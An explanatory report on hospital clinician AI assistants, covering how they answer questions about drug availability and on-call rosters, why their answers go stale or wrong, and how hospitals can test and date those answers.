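# AI assistants for hospital clinicians: how they err, how clinicians over-rely on them, and how to test and monitor them

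## What these assistants are and how they produce an answer

A clinician-facing assistant is software that answers questions from doctors, nurses or pharmacists in ordinary language. Hospitals began putting such assistants on staff phones in the late 2010s. Some early ones returned replies that people had written in advance. Many newer ones use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and writes an answer word by word.

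A doctor on a night shift has a patient with a suspected severe infection and an irregular heartbeat. She opens an app on her phone and asks who covers cardiology tonight, whether the hospital has a certain antibiotic, what dose to give, and what the hospital's sepsis protocol requires. (Sepsis is the body's life-threatening response to an infection, and a protocol is a hospital's own written instructions for managing a condition or procedure.) The app gives all four answers in one chat window and in the same format, whereas she would otherwise have to ring the switchboard, call the pharmacy, open a drug reference and search the intranet.

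The official answers are still in different source systems, the databases or documents that hold them. For the cardiologist, the source system is the call roster, which shows which clinician covers each service and when. For the antibiotic, it is the pharmacy's stock system rather than the formulary, which lists the drugs the hospital has approved but does not show what is in stock. The dose depends on both a drug reference and the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's computer system for patient notes, results and orders. The sepsis answer is in the current version of the protocol.

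### Bot MD at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital in Singapore, which has over 1,000 beds, introduced an app of this kind in November 2023. Bot MD (2023), the start-up that built it, announced jointly with the hospital that 1,500 doctors and nurses could search for hospital information in a single chat on their phones. The app connects to the staff directory and doctors' rosters of all 20 institutions in SingHealth, the public hospital group that includes Changi. It also searches the protocols on the hospital's intranet, the drug formulary and a database of drug images, and it links to outside references the hospital pays for, including UpToDate, a medical reference work, and MDCalc, a set of clinical calculators.

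Ng Wai Hoe, the hospital's chief executive, said the app saved its users an average of three hours of search time a week during a pilot. The announcement, which is the vendor's and the hospital's own account, includes no error rate, number of participants or explanation of how the hours were measured. The saving may well be real, but it doesn't show that the answers were right, because a quick answer saves search time even when it is wrong.

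Two details of the announcement are relevant to accuracy. Bot MD told clinicians they could check a drug's "availability" before prescribing, but the connections it listed include a formulary and no pharmacy stock system, so "available" may mean only that the hospital has approved the drug. Administrators also "sync" the formulary and protocols through a web dashboard, which suggests that the app answers from a copy.

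Changi was one of several customers. OpenGov Asia reported that the National University Health System, another Singapore hospital group, piloted a version in December 2019 and soon had over 500 staff using it. The developers collected the questions that the chatbot could not answer and trained it to answer them. Bot MD (2023) announced that Tan Tock Seng Hospital had extended the app to 1,000 doctors and nurses in December 2023, with call rosters, protocols and a catalogue of laboratory tests. Bot MD also supplied the National Kidney and Transplant Institute in the Philippines.

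The company has since shifted its business towards patients. By May 2026 its home page, *Supercharge your hospital and clinic revenue with AI Agents*, was advertising software that books appointments, answers patients' enquiries and monitors patients at home. The page shows the logos of several other SingHealth institutions but not Changi's, which is only weak evidence about whether Changi is still a customer. Bot MD also still offered the clinicians' app in Apple's App Store for call rosters, formularies and protocols, with a disclaimer that it does not replace clinical judgment. It is unclear from either page whether Changi's staff still use the app.

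Singapore's public hospitals can now build such tools themselves. In *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State* (2026), Tan told a conference in August that the national health technology agency, Synapxe, runs a common platform for generative AI and a second platform, AgentSea, on which healthcare staff had created over 12,000 AI agents. An agent here is a program that takes an objective and carries out a series of actions to reach it. Tan described the staff as exploring and experimenting, and did not say how many of the agents anyone relies on. Singapore General Hospital launched its own chatbot, Peach, for doctors in its preoperative clinic in December 2024 (The Straits Times, *AI chatbot to help SGH save money, time with pre-surgery assessments*, 2025).

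### Three kinds of assistant

Bot MD's app at Changi is a hospital lookup tool. It is useful mainly for local facts that no textbook contains, such as a colleague's phone number, the hospital's formulary and how the hospital treats sepsis.

An assistant inside the EHR answers from one patient's record. In June 2025, 33 doctors, nurses and other clinicians were testing Stanford Health Care's ChatEHR, according to the university's article *AI lets clinicians 'chat' with medical records*. They could ask whether a patient had allergies, what the latest cholesterol test showed, or whether an earlier colonoscopy was normal. Nigam Shah, who led its development, said that ChatEHR is not meant for medical advice. His team was still working on citations to show where in the record each piece of information came from.

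General medical reference assistants answer from published research and guidelines. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are of this kind. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a research centre, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he uses OpenEvidence for a simple lookup such as a drug dose and turns to a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. (Whether the specialised products beat general models at all is a matter of loud dispute.)

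None of the three would meet all of the night-shift doctor's needs on its own. OpenEvidence can give the usual dose of an antibiotic but has no information on the hospital's stock. An EHR assistant can report the patient's kidney function, which may change the dose, but has no access to the roster. A lookup app has the roster and the protocol but may not have access to the patient's record. These types overlap in practice. The Changi app opens UpToDate from the same chat in which it finds the cardiologist, so the user may not notice that the source has changed.

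### How many clinicians use them

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. Of those who answered the question about their own practice, 72 percent used AI for at least one task, up from 48 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2023. Another 9 percent were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The AMA adds the two groups together and reports 81 percent as "awareness or use", but it overstates the finding in its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, where it says that 81 percent "use AI in their practices".

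The most common task was summarising medical research and standards of care, which reference assistants do. Some 39 percent of physicians used AI for this, up from 13 percent two years earlier. The share using it to summarise patients' charts, which assistants inside the EHR do, rose from 12 to 28 percent. The AMA's list of leading uses does not include checking call rosters or drug stock. Usage figures for hospital lookup apps come from vendors. Bot MD, for example, claimed in 2023 that over 20,000 clinicians had used its app since 2018.

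A study led by Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, published in the medical journal *JAMA* on October 15, 2026, measured how clinicians use OpenEvidence. It followed about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The number using OpenEvidence each month grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. These clinicians sent about 270 million queries, roughly half of them on clinical decisions. A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that between 35 and 88 percent of questions were outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Clinicians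 are presumably least able to spot errors in those fields, but the study did not test whether the answers were right.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The *JAMA* Network also licenses content to the platform, as *OpenEvidence* (2026), a post on a French-language medical AI blog, notes.

Company figures are higher and harder to interpret. OpenEvidence's representatives told NBC News in the spring that roughly 650,000 US physicians, nearly two-thirds of the profession, actively used the tool, a figure repeated in Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026). The *JAMA* study found 556,200 physician users over the thirty months to June. The company may define a user or a physician differently, but active users at one moment should not outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. The preprint review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reports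 another company claim, that over 40 percent of US physicians use OpenEvidence daily. Spichak's article repeats this claim without the word "daily". *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that more than half of physicians in a survey by Doximity, an online network for physicians, said they use AI daily. That figure covers AI of every kind.

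### Three ways of producing an answer

**Matching the question to a prepared reply.** People write a stock of answers in advance and file them by topic. When a user types a question, the program compares its wording with the stored topics and returns the text of the closest one. It shows a short menu if several topics fit, or displays a message saying so if none does. Because the program writes no new sentences, it cannot make up a dose. But it can pick the wrong topic, and it will keep returning an outdated reply until someone rewrites it.

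This kind of assistant most often fails by giving no answer. In *Physicians' Perceptions of the Use of a Chatbot for Information Seeking*, Koman, Fauvelle and colleagues (2020) had ten French physicians try a pilot chatbot that covered a single drug and drew all its information from official regulatory documents. The physicians asked 52 questions. The chatbot answered 24, only 7 of them at the first attempt, and failed to understand the other 28. All ten physicians found the information clear but too general. One said that if the chatbot did not understand her during a consultation, she would put it aside and look elsewhere. This failure is irritating but fairly safe, because the physician knows she has no answer. The study was tiny and used 2018 technology.

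An LLM on its own writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on the preceding words and patterns learned in training. It does not check the finished sentence against a hospital's records. Its answer can therefore contain a hallucination, which is content that is fabricated or unsupported by the source or the patient record. Hallucinations read as smoothly as the rest of the answer.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software first finds relevant passages in a set of documents and a language model then answers from them. Typically, the software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The language model receives the question and those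 passages and writes a reply, often with links to the text it used. OpenEvidence uses RAG on a curated set of sources and cites them explicitly, according to the preprint review.

RAG handles unforeseen wording better than prepared replies do, but it can go wrong at more points. The right document may be missing from the collection, or an old version may sit beside the new one. The search may fetch the paragraph on children when the patient is an adult. Even when the search finds the right passage, the LLM may add a sentence that the passage does not support.

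**Querying a live database.** The software turns the question into a structured request. For example, "Who covers cardiology?" becomes a service (cardiology), a site (Changi) and a time (now). The program sends this request to the roster system, which returns a name and a number, and the LLM or a fixed template puts them into a sentence. The model doesn't need to have learned anything about the cardiologists, but it must fill in the fields correctly, which is not trivial in an app that covers 20 institutions. The roster record must also be correct.

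The agents that Tan described chain many such requests together. Ardic (2026) reviewed the evidence on them in *Clinical AI agents* and found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective evaluation in routine care. The case for querying a source system directly therefore rests more on reasoning than on results from hospital wards.

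An app may combine all three methods, and vendors seldom make it easy to tell which one produced a given answer. Bot MD described a proprietary "A.I. chat engine" in 2023 and a "RAG/LLM model" by 2026. On a product page, *Boost your hospital productivity with a Super App*, the company offers to "integrate" roster systems such as Amion, which could mean querying them live or copying their data every night.

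### Four questions with different clocks

The difference between a query and a copy matters more for some questions than for others. For each of the night-shift doctor's four questions, the table shows who holds the true answer and how quickly it changes. The entries come from reasoning about how hospitals work, not from measurement.

| Question | Who holds the true answer | How fast it changes | Suitable way of answering |
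|---|---|---|---|
| Who covers cardiology? | The department, in its call roster | Within minutes, when two doctors swap | Live query |
| Is the drug available? | The pharmacy, in its stock system | With each delivery and each dose dispensed | Live query |
| What dose? | A drug reference for the usual dose; the EHR for the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs | Over months or years for the reference; within hours for the patient | Retrieval, plus a live query of the record |
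| What does the sepsis protocol require? | The committee or department that wrote it | At each revision, often years apart | Retrieval or a prepared reply |

A stale answer is one that was correct when the app copied the hospital's data but has since become false. For example, an app might copy the data at six each morning. If the hospital revises its sepsis protocol once a year, the app's copy will be out of date for at most one day a year. But the app will name the wrong doctor all night if two doctors swap a shift at three in the afternoon. A better language model would give the same wrong name, because the error comes from the outdated copy and is not a hallucination.

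*RIP Hard Copy Roster* (Teo, 2023) describes how one pharmacist at Singapore General Hospital draws up a monthly roster for more than 100 colleagues, who can then swap duties on their phones at any time. A live query would catch those swaps if staff record them, but it would not repair a fault in the source system. Rooster, a Singapore government system that sends critical test results to the clinician on duty, went live in seven institutions in July 2024. It was not until the second quarter of 2025 that its builders made it skip doctors on leave and exclude those who had left, according to the development log in Singapore Government's *Rooster*.

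A single accuracy figure for a whole app can hide poor performance on some kinds of question. In an invented example, nine in ten questions concern protocols, and the app answers 98 percent of them correctly. The rest concern the roster, and it answers 70 percent of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is about 95 percent. A doctor who has had weeks of good protocol answers may develop automation complacency, which means checking the app less than its error rate warrants. She may then call whichever cardiologist it names without checking the roster.

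## Wrong answers about whether a drug is available

The night-shift doctor's question about the antibiotic, "Do we have it?", can mean at least five different things, even though the answer is yes or no. An assistant may answer a different question from the one she meant. Researchers have hardly measured how often this happens, and no published study seems to have compared an assistant's answers about stock with what was on the pharmacy's shelves. The concern rests mainly on how hospitals store and count drugs, with some support from studies of related errors.

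### Five meanings of "available"

A drug is available in the broadest sense once the national regulator has licensed it, and in a narrower sense if it is on the hospital's formulary. Even then, the pharmacy may have none in stock today, or the ward's own cupboard may not hold a dose at night, when the main pharmacy may be shut. A patient who gets the drug on the ward may also be unable to afford it after discharge if no insurer or public scheme subsidises it for their diagnosis.

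A formulary can list an antibiotic that has run out, and a pharmacy can hold an unlisted drug because a specialist ordered it for one patient. Two doctors can also type the same question about whether a drug is available and mean different things. A doctor treating sepsis needs a dose within the hour, so she wants to know whether the drug is in the ward cupboard. A doctor writing a three-month prescription in a clinic wants to know only whether it is subsidised.

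An app with no access to the hospital's stock might draw on a national shortage list, which doesn't show what that hospital has. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) counted 227 active US shortages in the second quarter of 2026 (AJMC, *Active US Drug Shortages Rise for Third Straight Quarter*, 2026), up from 216 at the end of 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review, *New drug shortages hit 20-year low*). The US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, counted only 75 drugs in shortage in its report on 2025 (RAPS, *USP drug shortages declined in 2025 but are lasting longer*), presumably because the two bodies define a shortage differently. The US regulator, the FDA, updates its database daily, but the updates reflect manufacturing recoveries, regulatory actions and the way the FDA classifies shortages, as well as what a hospital can get that day (Becker's Hospital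 Review, *8 new drugs in shortage*).

Early warnings from manufacturers are an even poorer guide. *Drug Supply Shortages* (Lyons, 2026) summarises a study of supply disruption reports from 2017 to 2021. Only 13.7 percent of the reports were followed within six months by a shortage, defined as a fall of at least 33 percent in units purchased nationally. Of the comparison drugs with no reported disruption, 4.1 percent also had a shortage. An assistant that treated these reports as stock data would tell clinicians that many drugs were unavailable when hospitals could still buy them, and would list a few as available when hospitals could not.

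### From the drug's name to the shelf

An assistant that answers from the hospital's records has to get several steps right in turn. Suppose a doctor types "Do we have pip-taz?", using the ward shorthand for piperacillin-tazobactam, an antibiotic that hospitals often use for sepsis.

The software must match that shorthand to an entry in the drug file. If it finds no match, it may reply that the drug is unavailable when it has only failed to recognise the name. A match to the wrong entry is worse, because the doctor then gets a correct stock figure for another drug. Language models do misread drug names. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed the output of an assistant in Kenyan clinics and found 50 hallucinations, 14 of which were misidentified drugs or wrongly expanded acronyms. *A comparative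 study of the performance of different large language models* tested models on the Chinese licensing examination for pharmacists, and several invented drug names when the questions were obscure or detailed. Neither study involved a stock lookup, but a lookup also starts with identifying the drug.

A drug usually comes as several products. A pharmacy may have the 2.25-gram vials of piperacillin-tazobactam but have run out of the 4.5-gram ones, or it may have only tablets of a drug when the patient cannot swallow. An app that counts all the products together will answer "yes" when asked about the one that is missing. Suppliers also discontinue individual strengths. Becker's Hospital Review noted that Slayback Pharma discontinued the sedative dexmedetomidine at 4 micrograms per millilitre on June 5. A record kept under the drug's name alone would not show that change.

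An assistant that checks only the formulary will say that a listed drug is available even when it has run out, and that an unlisted drug is unavailable even when the pharmacy has it in stock. Hospitals also restrict some listed drugs, for instance to patients whose treatment an infection specialist has approved, and a simple "yes" omits that condition.

The stock count is closer to what the doctor wants to know, but it can still be misleading. A nurse may take the last vial before anyone records it, or the pharmacy may be keeping the remaining vials for particular patients. Staff also have to reconfigure the hospital's EHR and pharmacy automation for each new shortage, as AJMC notes. If the pharmacy switches to a substitute product and nobody links the new code to the old name, the app will report zero even though the substitute is in stock. Delivery dates are even less reliable. AJMC (2025)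 reported an urgent need for earlier notice of shortages and more accurate release dates, so a date in the pharmacy's system may be little more than the supplier's guess.

A stock count can also mislead clinicians if it omits where the drug is kept. Twelve vials in the main pharmacy are of little use at night if nobody on duty can open it, and a nurse given only a combined total for two sites may go to the wrong building.

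Small error rates add up over five steps. If each step went right 97 percent of the time (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, the whole answer would be right only about 86 percent of the time.

A language model that answers from its training alone cannot take most of these steps. Formularies are often internal documents that hospitals keep revising, so a model has had little chance to learn any particular one, and direct tests of that knowledge are hard to find. The closest evidence is *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, which tested general-purpose models that had only the text of each prescription and could not connect to hospital systems. The models did poorly when the right answer depended on the patient's data, and there is no reason to expect them to do better when it depends on the pharmacy's data.

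### A false "yes" and a false "no"

A false "yes" from an assistant delays the patient's dose. The doctor prescribes an antibiotic, the nurse finds the shelf empty, someone rings the pharmacy, and the doctor has to choose another drug, a delay that matters in sepsis. In *Can AI Help Predict Drug Shortages?*, Okafor (2026) recalls being a pharmacist intern on call at a Nigerian teaching hospital in 2021, when a patient with severe pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, needed magnesium sulfate. The hospital had none, the nearby pharmacies were closed, and the patient died. No assistant had given a wrong answer in that case, but a false "yes" in a similar emergency would use up some of the little time the team has to look elsewhere.

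When an assistant wrongly reports that a drug is unavailable, the error goes unnoticed because it causes no delay. The doctor reads that the hospital has no piperacillin-tazobactam and prescribes her second choice, and nobody checks the shelf where the first choice is stored. The harm depends on how good the second choice is. Sackett (2026) writes in *When the Drug Isn't Available* that substitutions and changes of treatment can deal with most shortages with little effect on patients. A false report that a drug is unavailable will therefore often be harmless too.

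Wrongly telling a clinician that a drug is unavailable is most serious when there is no reasonable alternative. Doctors use the chemotherapy drug ifosfamide in curative treatment of testicular cancer and sarcoma, and *Cancer Drug Shortages Persist Into Fourth Year, NCCN Data Show* (Caffrey, 2026) reports that 94 percent of the US cancer centres in a 2026 survey were short of it. With ifosfamide, this error could weaken or delay curative treatment, but an oncologist would probably check with the pharmacist before changing the plan. Harm is more likely for a patient with an ordinary infection, because the doctor has a slightly worse drug available and no reason to check.

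When the app gives a false "yes", staff find the shelf empty, make a phone call and perhaps file an incident report. An unnecessary substitution after a false "no" looks like any other prescription. A hospital that relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about false "yes" answers, whatever the true proportion of each error. If it then adjusts the app to answer "no" in doubtful cases, complaints will fall and prescribing may get worse.

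### The pharmacy chatbot at Paris Saint-Joseph

*Answering Hospital Caregivers' Questions at Any Time* (Daniel, de Chevigny and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest published account of an assistant for questions about drug availability, though it predates today's language models. It describes a chatbot that the pharmacy at Paris Saint-Joseph, a 592-bed non-profit hospital, built so that nurses could get answers at any hour without telephoning.

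In February 2021 the team collected 50 common questions from staff in five units, most of them cancer units. Fourteen were about the compatibility and stability of injectable drugs, 13 were about how to give a drug, and only 2 were about availability. A tool that got every availability question wrong could therefore still answer 96 percent of a list like this one correctly.

The pharmacists wrote 32 documents, checked them against official references, and turned them into 41 topics, each with a branching script. The chatbot used IBM's Watson software to recognise what a nurse was asking and then followed the script, so it gave prepared replies. It accepted brand names, generic names and misspellings, and listed matching drugs as the nurse typed. Letting the nurse pick from a list is safer than having the chatbot guess without telling her, because she can see which drug the answer is about.

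Twenty people, 14 of them nurses or head nurses and 6 from the pharmacy, tried the assistant in 20-minute sessions in early 2022 and held 214 conversations with it. Fourteen of the 20 were satisfied or very satisfied, and the average rating for its speed was 8.2 out of 10.

The chatbot also received a "relevance" score of 76 percent, which measures whether users liked its answers, not whether they were accurate. Users could give a thumbs up or a thumbs down after each conversation, and the score is the share of these ratings that were thumbs up. It leaves out conversations that users broke off, and Daniel and colleagues accept that this may have inflated it. They also report a figure of 146 out of 214 conversations, without making clear what it counts. If 146 conversations ran to the end, about 111 of them got a thumbs up, which is 52 percent of the total. If 146 is the number of thumbs up,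 the share is 68 percent. Nobody checked the replies against the hospital's stock, and a nurse who asks whether the hospital has a drug can't mark the reply as wrong because she doesn't yet know the answer.

The team could not connect the chatbot to the pharmacy's software because their interfaces were incompatible, so the chatbot could not look up stock. The team planned to update the prepared answers between once a month and twice a year, depending on how often the information changed and how critical it was. A manager could post urgent news, such as a serious stock-out, in a banner that users would see when they opened the chatbot, but this depended on the pharmacy's buyers keeping the manager informed. The team also recognised that extending the chatbot to the hospital group's second site would mean allowing for differences in which drugs each site had.

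### Unavailable drugs in Kenya and an outdated approval in Germany

A clinician in Kenya reported that an assistant suggested unavailable medicines even though nobody had asked it about stock. Penda Health, a private company with 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi, added the assistant, AI Consult, to its EHR in early 2024. When a clinician pressed a button, the software sent the visit notes to one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which returned suggestions for diagnosis and treatment. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 42 staff in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. The clinician found the suggestions generally accurate but said they sometimes included medicines "that aren't available in Kenya". Four people reported that the assistant had misidentified drugs, for example by mistaking Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic.

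Including a drug in a treatment plan implies that the patient can get it. AI Consult had little basis for that assurance. Penda's staff wrote instructions to adapt the model to local conditions, but the model had no documents to search, and for each case it received only the record of that visit. A hospital that tests only direct questions about availability would miss treatment plans that include unavailable drugs.

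Agweyu and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that suggestions of unavailable drugs undermined clinicians' confidence in the technology, which is a stronger claim than the interviews support. Obong'o and colleagues describe the errors as rare and report that confidence grew over time, with training and support from colleagues. The share of visits in which clinicians used the tool rose from 4 to 47 percent in eight months. 99.5 percent of their ratings were positive, although they rated fewer than a third of its responses. Suggesting a drug that nobody in Kenya sells is also a fairly safe mistake, since a local clinician will often spot it at once. She is much less likely to notice the mistake if her clinic normally stocks the drug but ran out yesterday.

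An assistant can also be wrong about whether regulators have approved a drug, even though approvals change far more slowly than stock. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ten chatbots for patients with rheumatic diseases in Germany. Each used RAG on the latest valid German guideline for one disease. One reply stated that no JAK inhibitor, a type of drug that dampens the immune system, had specific approval for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Regulators had by then approved some, but the guideline did not yet include those approvals. The chatbot had found the right passage and reported it accurately, so a patient who checked the citation would have found the same outdated statement.

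### How quickly a copy goes out of date

How often a copied answer is stale depends on how often the drug's status changes and how often the app copies the data. Let *r* be the average number of changes per week and *T* the number of weeks between copies. If changes come at random and at a steady rate, the chance that nothing has changed *t* weeks after a copy is e^(−rt). The doctor may ask at any moment between two copies, so *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*. The average of e^(−rt) over that interval is (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT), and the chance that the status has changed since the last copy is therefore:

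1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

There are no published figures for *r* inside a hospital, so the two rates in the table are illustrative. At 0.02 changes per week, a drug's status changes about once a year. At 0.5, it changes every two weeks, as it might in a shortage, when small deliveries arrive and run out.

| Time between copies | Stable drug (*r* = 0.02) | Drug in shortage (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
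| 1 day | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 1 week | 1% | 21% |
| 4 weeks | 4% | 57% |
| 26 weeks | 22% | 92% |

The Paris team's schedule of monthly to twice-yearly updates covers roughly the bottom two rows. It would suit a page on crushing tablets but would be far too slow for a drug in shortage.

The formula somewhat overestimates how often the copy is wrong, because a second change can undo the first. If the drug runs out and returns to stock at the same rate of 0.5, a copy that the app renews every four weeks is wrong about 38 percent of the time, although the chance that the drug's stock status has changed at least once is 57 percent. A copy made while the drug is in stock produces false "yes" answers after it runs out, and one made while the drug is out of stock produces false "no" answers after the next delivery.

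Doctors tend to ask about drugs whose availability is changing, because they usually check when they have a reason for doubt, such as an email about a shortage or an order that the pharmacy sent back. An app can therefore give many wrong answers even if its vendor truthfully reports that nearly all of its availability data are correct, since the availability of most drugs rarely changes. Suppose that 5 percent of a hospital's drugs are in shortage and the app copies the data every four weeks. If doctors asked about all drugs equally often, about 7 percent of the answers would come from out-of-date data. If half the questions were about the drugs in shortage, the figure would be about 30 percent. That questions cluster in this way is an inference from why doctors ask, and a hospital could test it by comparing its question log with its list of shortages.

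Shortages give doctors many reasons to ask whether a drug is available. *Cancer drug shortages worsen* (Jeffries, October 2026) attributes the worsening to disruptions at Pfizer and rising demand. Almost half of the new US shortages in 2026 involved products with a single manufacturer, according to AJMC, so a problem at one company can raise the same question in many hospitals at once. In the survey Caffrey described, 61 percent of cancer centres were keeping patients on their intended doses only through measures such as cutting waste and conserving stock.

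National shortage lists change much more slowly than a hospital's stock. US shortages now last five years on average, according to CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*. At that rate, a copy of the national list updated every four weeks would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time about whether a listed drug was still in shortage. But it would be nearly useless to the night-shift doctor, because her hospital can run out of a drug and restock it dozens of times during the five years it stays on the list.

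### Live queries, dates and abstention

The case for these remedies rests on reasoning about how the errors arise, because studies that test them for drug stock are lacking.

A live query to the pharmacy system avoids the delay between copies of the stock data. The query should return the product, strength, quantity, location and time of the count, and the app should show them all. An answer such as "Piperacillin-tazobactam 4.5 g: 12 vials, main pharmacy, 02:40" lets the doctor check that it matches her question, which a plain "yes" would not. Live queries can't correct a miscount in the source system, and they depend on the kind of connection that the Paris team couldn't make. They also sometimes fail. If the app then switches to last month's copy without telling users, it is more dangerous than an app that never had a connection, because users have learned to trust it.

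Where a hospital can only copy the data, each answer should give the date on which someone last checked the fact itself. The date of the chat message doesn't show this, and the upload date is little better, since a file uploaded this morning may contain a list from March. In the German case, the useful date would have been that of the guideline's last review of drug approvals. The answer should also name its source, for example "On the hospital formulary as of 1 November; stock not checked", so that a doctor doesn't take approval to mean the drug is in stock.

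Even with a date, the doctor has to judge whether the copy is too old, and she can't be expected to know how fast each drug's status changes. The hospital can instead set a time limit in advance, after which the app abstains, meaning that it declines to answer and sends the user to a person or a source. By the reasoning behind the formula, the chance that the status has changed *t* weeks after the copy was made is 1 − e^(−rt). To keep that chance below 5 percent, the app should stop answering from the copy after about 18 days for the stable drug in the table and about 17 hours for the drug in shortage. No single limit suits both, so the app needs at least a list of the drugs currently in short supply, which the pharmacy will normally have.

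Wilhelmi and colleagues found that the German chatbots declined 263 of 6,291 questions, 45 of which could have been answered from the guideline, according to a rheumatologist who reviewed the refusals. An app that declines too readily will send nurses back to the telephone, which the Paris pharmacists built theirs to avoid. A refusal does less harm if it includes useful information. If a nurse asks about a drug in shortage at three in the morning, the app can still report that the drug is on the formulary, show the last stock count with its age, and give the number of the on-call pharmacist.

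## Wrong answers about who is on call, and scheduling errors

Hospital staff often contacted the wrong doctor long before they could ask an AI assistant. Brian Wong, a physician at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues reviewed two months of pages (short messages sent to the pagers doctors carry) from early 2008 at two of the university's teaching hospitals. Gupta and Khanna (2016), in *Getting the (Right) Doctor, Right Away*, report that 1,409 of the 10,190 pages, or 14 percent, went to the wrong physician. About 15 percent of these were emergencies that needed an immediate response, and about a third needed one within an hour. If those shares hold for all 1,409, the wrong physician received an average of about eleven urgent or emergency pages a day across the two hospitals.

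The true error rate was probably higher. Kim (2009), in *Less is More*, explains that Wong counted a page as an error only if the doctor was off duty. A page to a doctor who was at work but was not caring for the patient counted as correct.

HealthDay's *Pages to Doctors Don't Always Hit the Mark* (2009) reports that 36 percent of the wrong pages reached doctors on the day after an on-call shift. Wong blamed many of the errors on switched digits and outdated paper schedules. He once received a wrong page on a Saturday off. A nurse had repeatedly tried to reach another doctor, whose patient had chest pains, but someone had switched two digits when copying the number from the paper schedule to the whiteboard. The study did not establish whether the wrong pages harmed anyone.

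An assistant that reads a wrong roster will repeat the wrong name, and the nurse will have less reason to doubt it. On a whiteboard, she can see a smudged number or notice that the names are yesterday's. A switchboard operator may remember that the doctor went home ill. The app shows the same entry as a clean sentence with a call button, on every ward at once. This comparison is inferred rather than measured. However, an assistant that reads the roster directly avoids the hand-copying that misled the nurse in Wong's story. Whether it would do better than 14 percent depends on how many errors arise in copying and how many are already in the roster, and the accounts of the Toronto study don't give that split.

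### What the question leaves out

A question such as "Who covers cardiology?" omits most of what a program needs to look up the answer. TigerConnect, a US company that sells messaging software to hospitals, has an AI agent for such questions. *Optimizing On-Call Workflows with AI at TigerConnect*, by the company's contractor Tribe AI, describes how the prototype worked. A language model first classified the request as a question about who is on call, a search for a colleague's contact details or a request to swap a shift. For an on-call question, further model calls extracted the date and the job role. The program used these to search the scheduling tables and then narrowed the results.

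An assistant can look up the wrong service. A large hospital may have separate rosters for general cardiology, blocked arteries and heart rhythm problems, and a doctor with a patient in a dangerous rhythm may type only "cardiology". If one app serves several hospitals, the assistant can also look up the wrong hospital.

The program also needs the doctor's role. Gupta and Khanna describe a 57-year-old woman who became short of breath after hip surgery. Her X-ray showed a collapsed lung. The radiologist knew this might need emergency treatment but could not find out who was "first call", the doctor who answers first for a patient. She had to ring the recovery unit and ask a nurse to look it up in the online schedule. The patient recovered without lasting harm. An assistant could have saved the radiologist that phone call, but only if it returned the first-call doctor and not the backup or the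 head of the team.

Some questions about who is on call have two right answers. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Constraint-Optimization Scheduler to Optimize On-Call Schedule Equity* describes an Israeli children's hospital with nine night calls every day, including two for the neonatal intensive care unit and two for the emergency department, one for a senior doctor and one for a junior. If a nurse asks who is on call for the neonatal unit and the app shows one name, she can't tell that it left out the other.

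The roster must also include any swaps, and two doctors who agree one by text message leave it wrong for everybody.

Finally, the program has to find the right person's number. TigerConnect's prototype used approximate matching, which copes with misspelt names but can also select the wrong Dr Tan in a hospital that has several. Even the right name doesn't help if two digits of the number are swapped, as happened with Wong's Saturday page.

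### Half past midnight on Saturday

An app can name the wrong doctor after midnight even when every step works as its programmer intended, which makes the error easy to miss. Suppose a hospital files each cardiology night shift under the date on which it starts. Dr Lim has Friday's shift, from 20:00 on Friday to 08:00 on Saturday, and Dr Rao has Saturday's, which starts at 20:00. At 00:30 on Saturday, a doctor asks the app who covers cardiology "today". If the app looks up Saturday's date, it will name Dr Rao, although Dr Lim is on call until 08:00.

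The language model correctly converts "today" to Saturday's date. The program then looks up the night shift for that date and returns Dr Rao, whose shift starts in nineteen and a half hours, instead of Dr Lim, who is on duty now.

The program should instead compare the current time with the start and end of each shift, and return the one for which:

start ≤ now < end

Friday's shift meets this condition at 00:30 on Saturday, and Saturday's does not. The condition excludes the end time so that only the incoming doctor matches at exactly 08:00.

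During a night shift from 20:00 to 08:00, a lookup by date gives the right name until midnight and the wrong one after that. It therefore fails for two-thirds of every night shift but never during office hours, when the hospital's IT staff are most likely to test it.

The server's clock can hide the fault or make it worse. Many servers run on Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard from which local times are offset. In Singapore the UTC date changes at 08:00 local time, when Dr Lim hands over in this example, so a lookup by UTC date would happen to be right all night. In Toronto the UTC date changes at 19:00 or 20:00, depending on the season, so the same software would name the next night's doctor for the whole shift.

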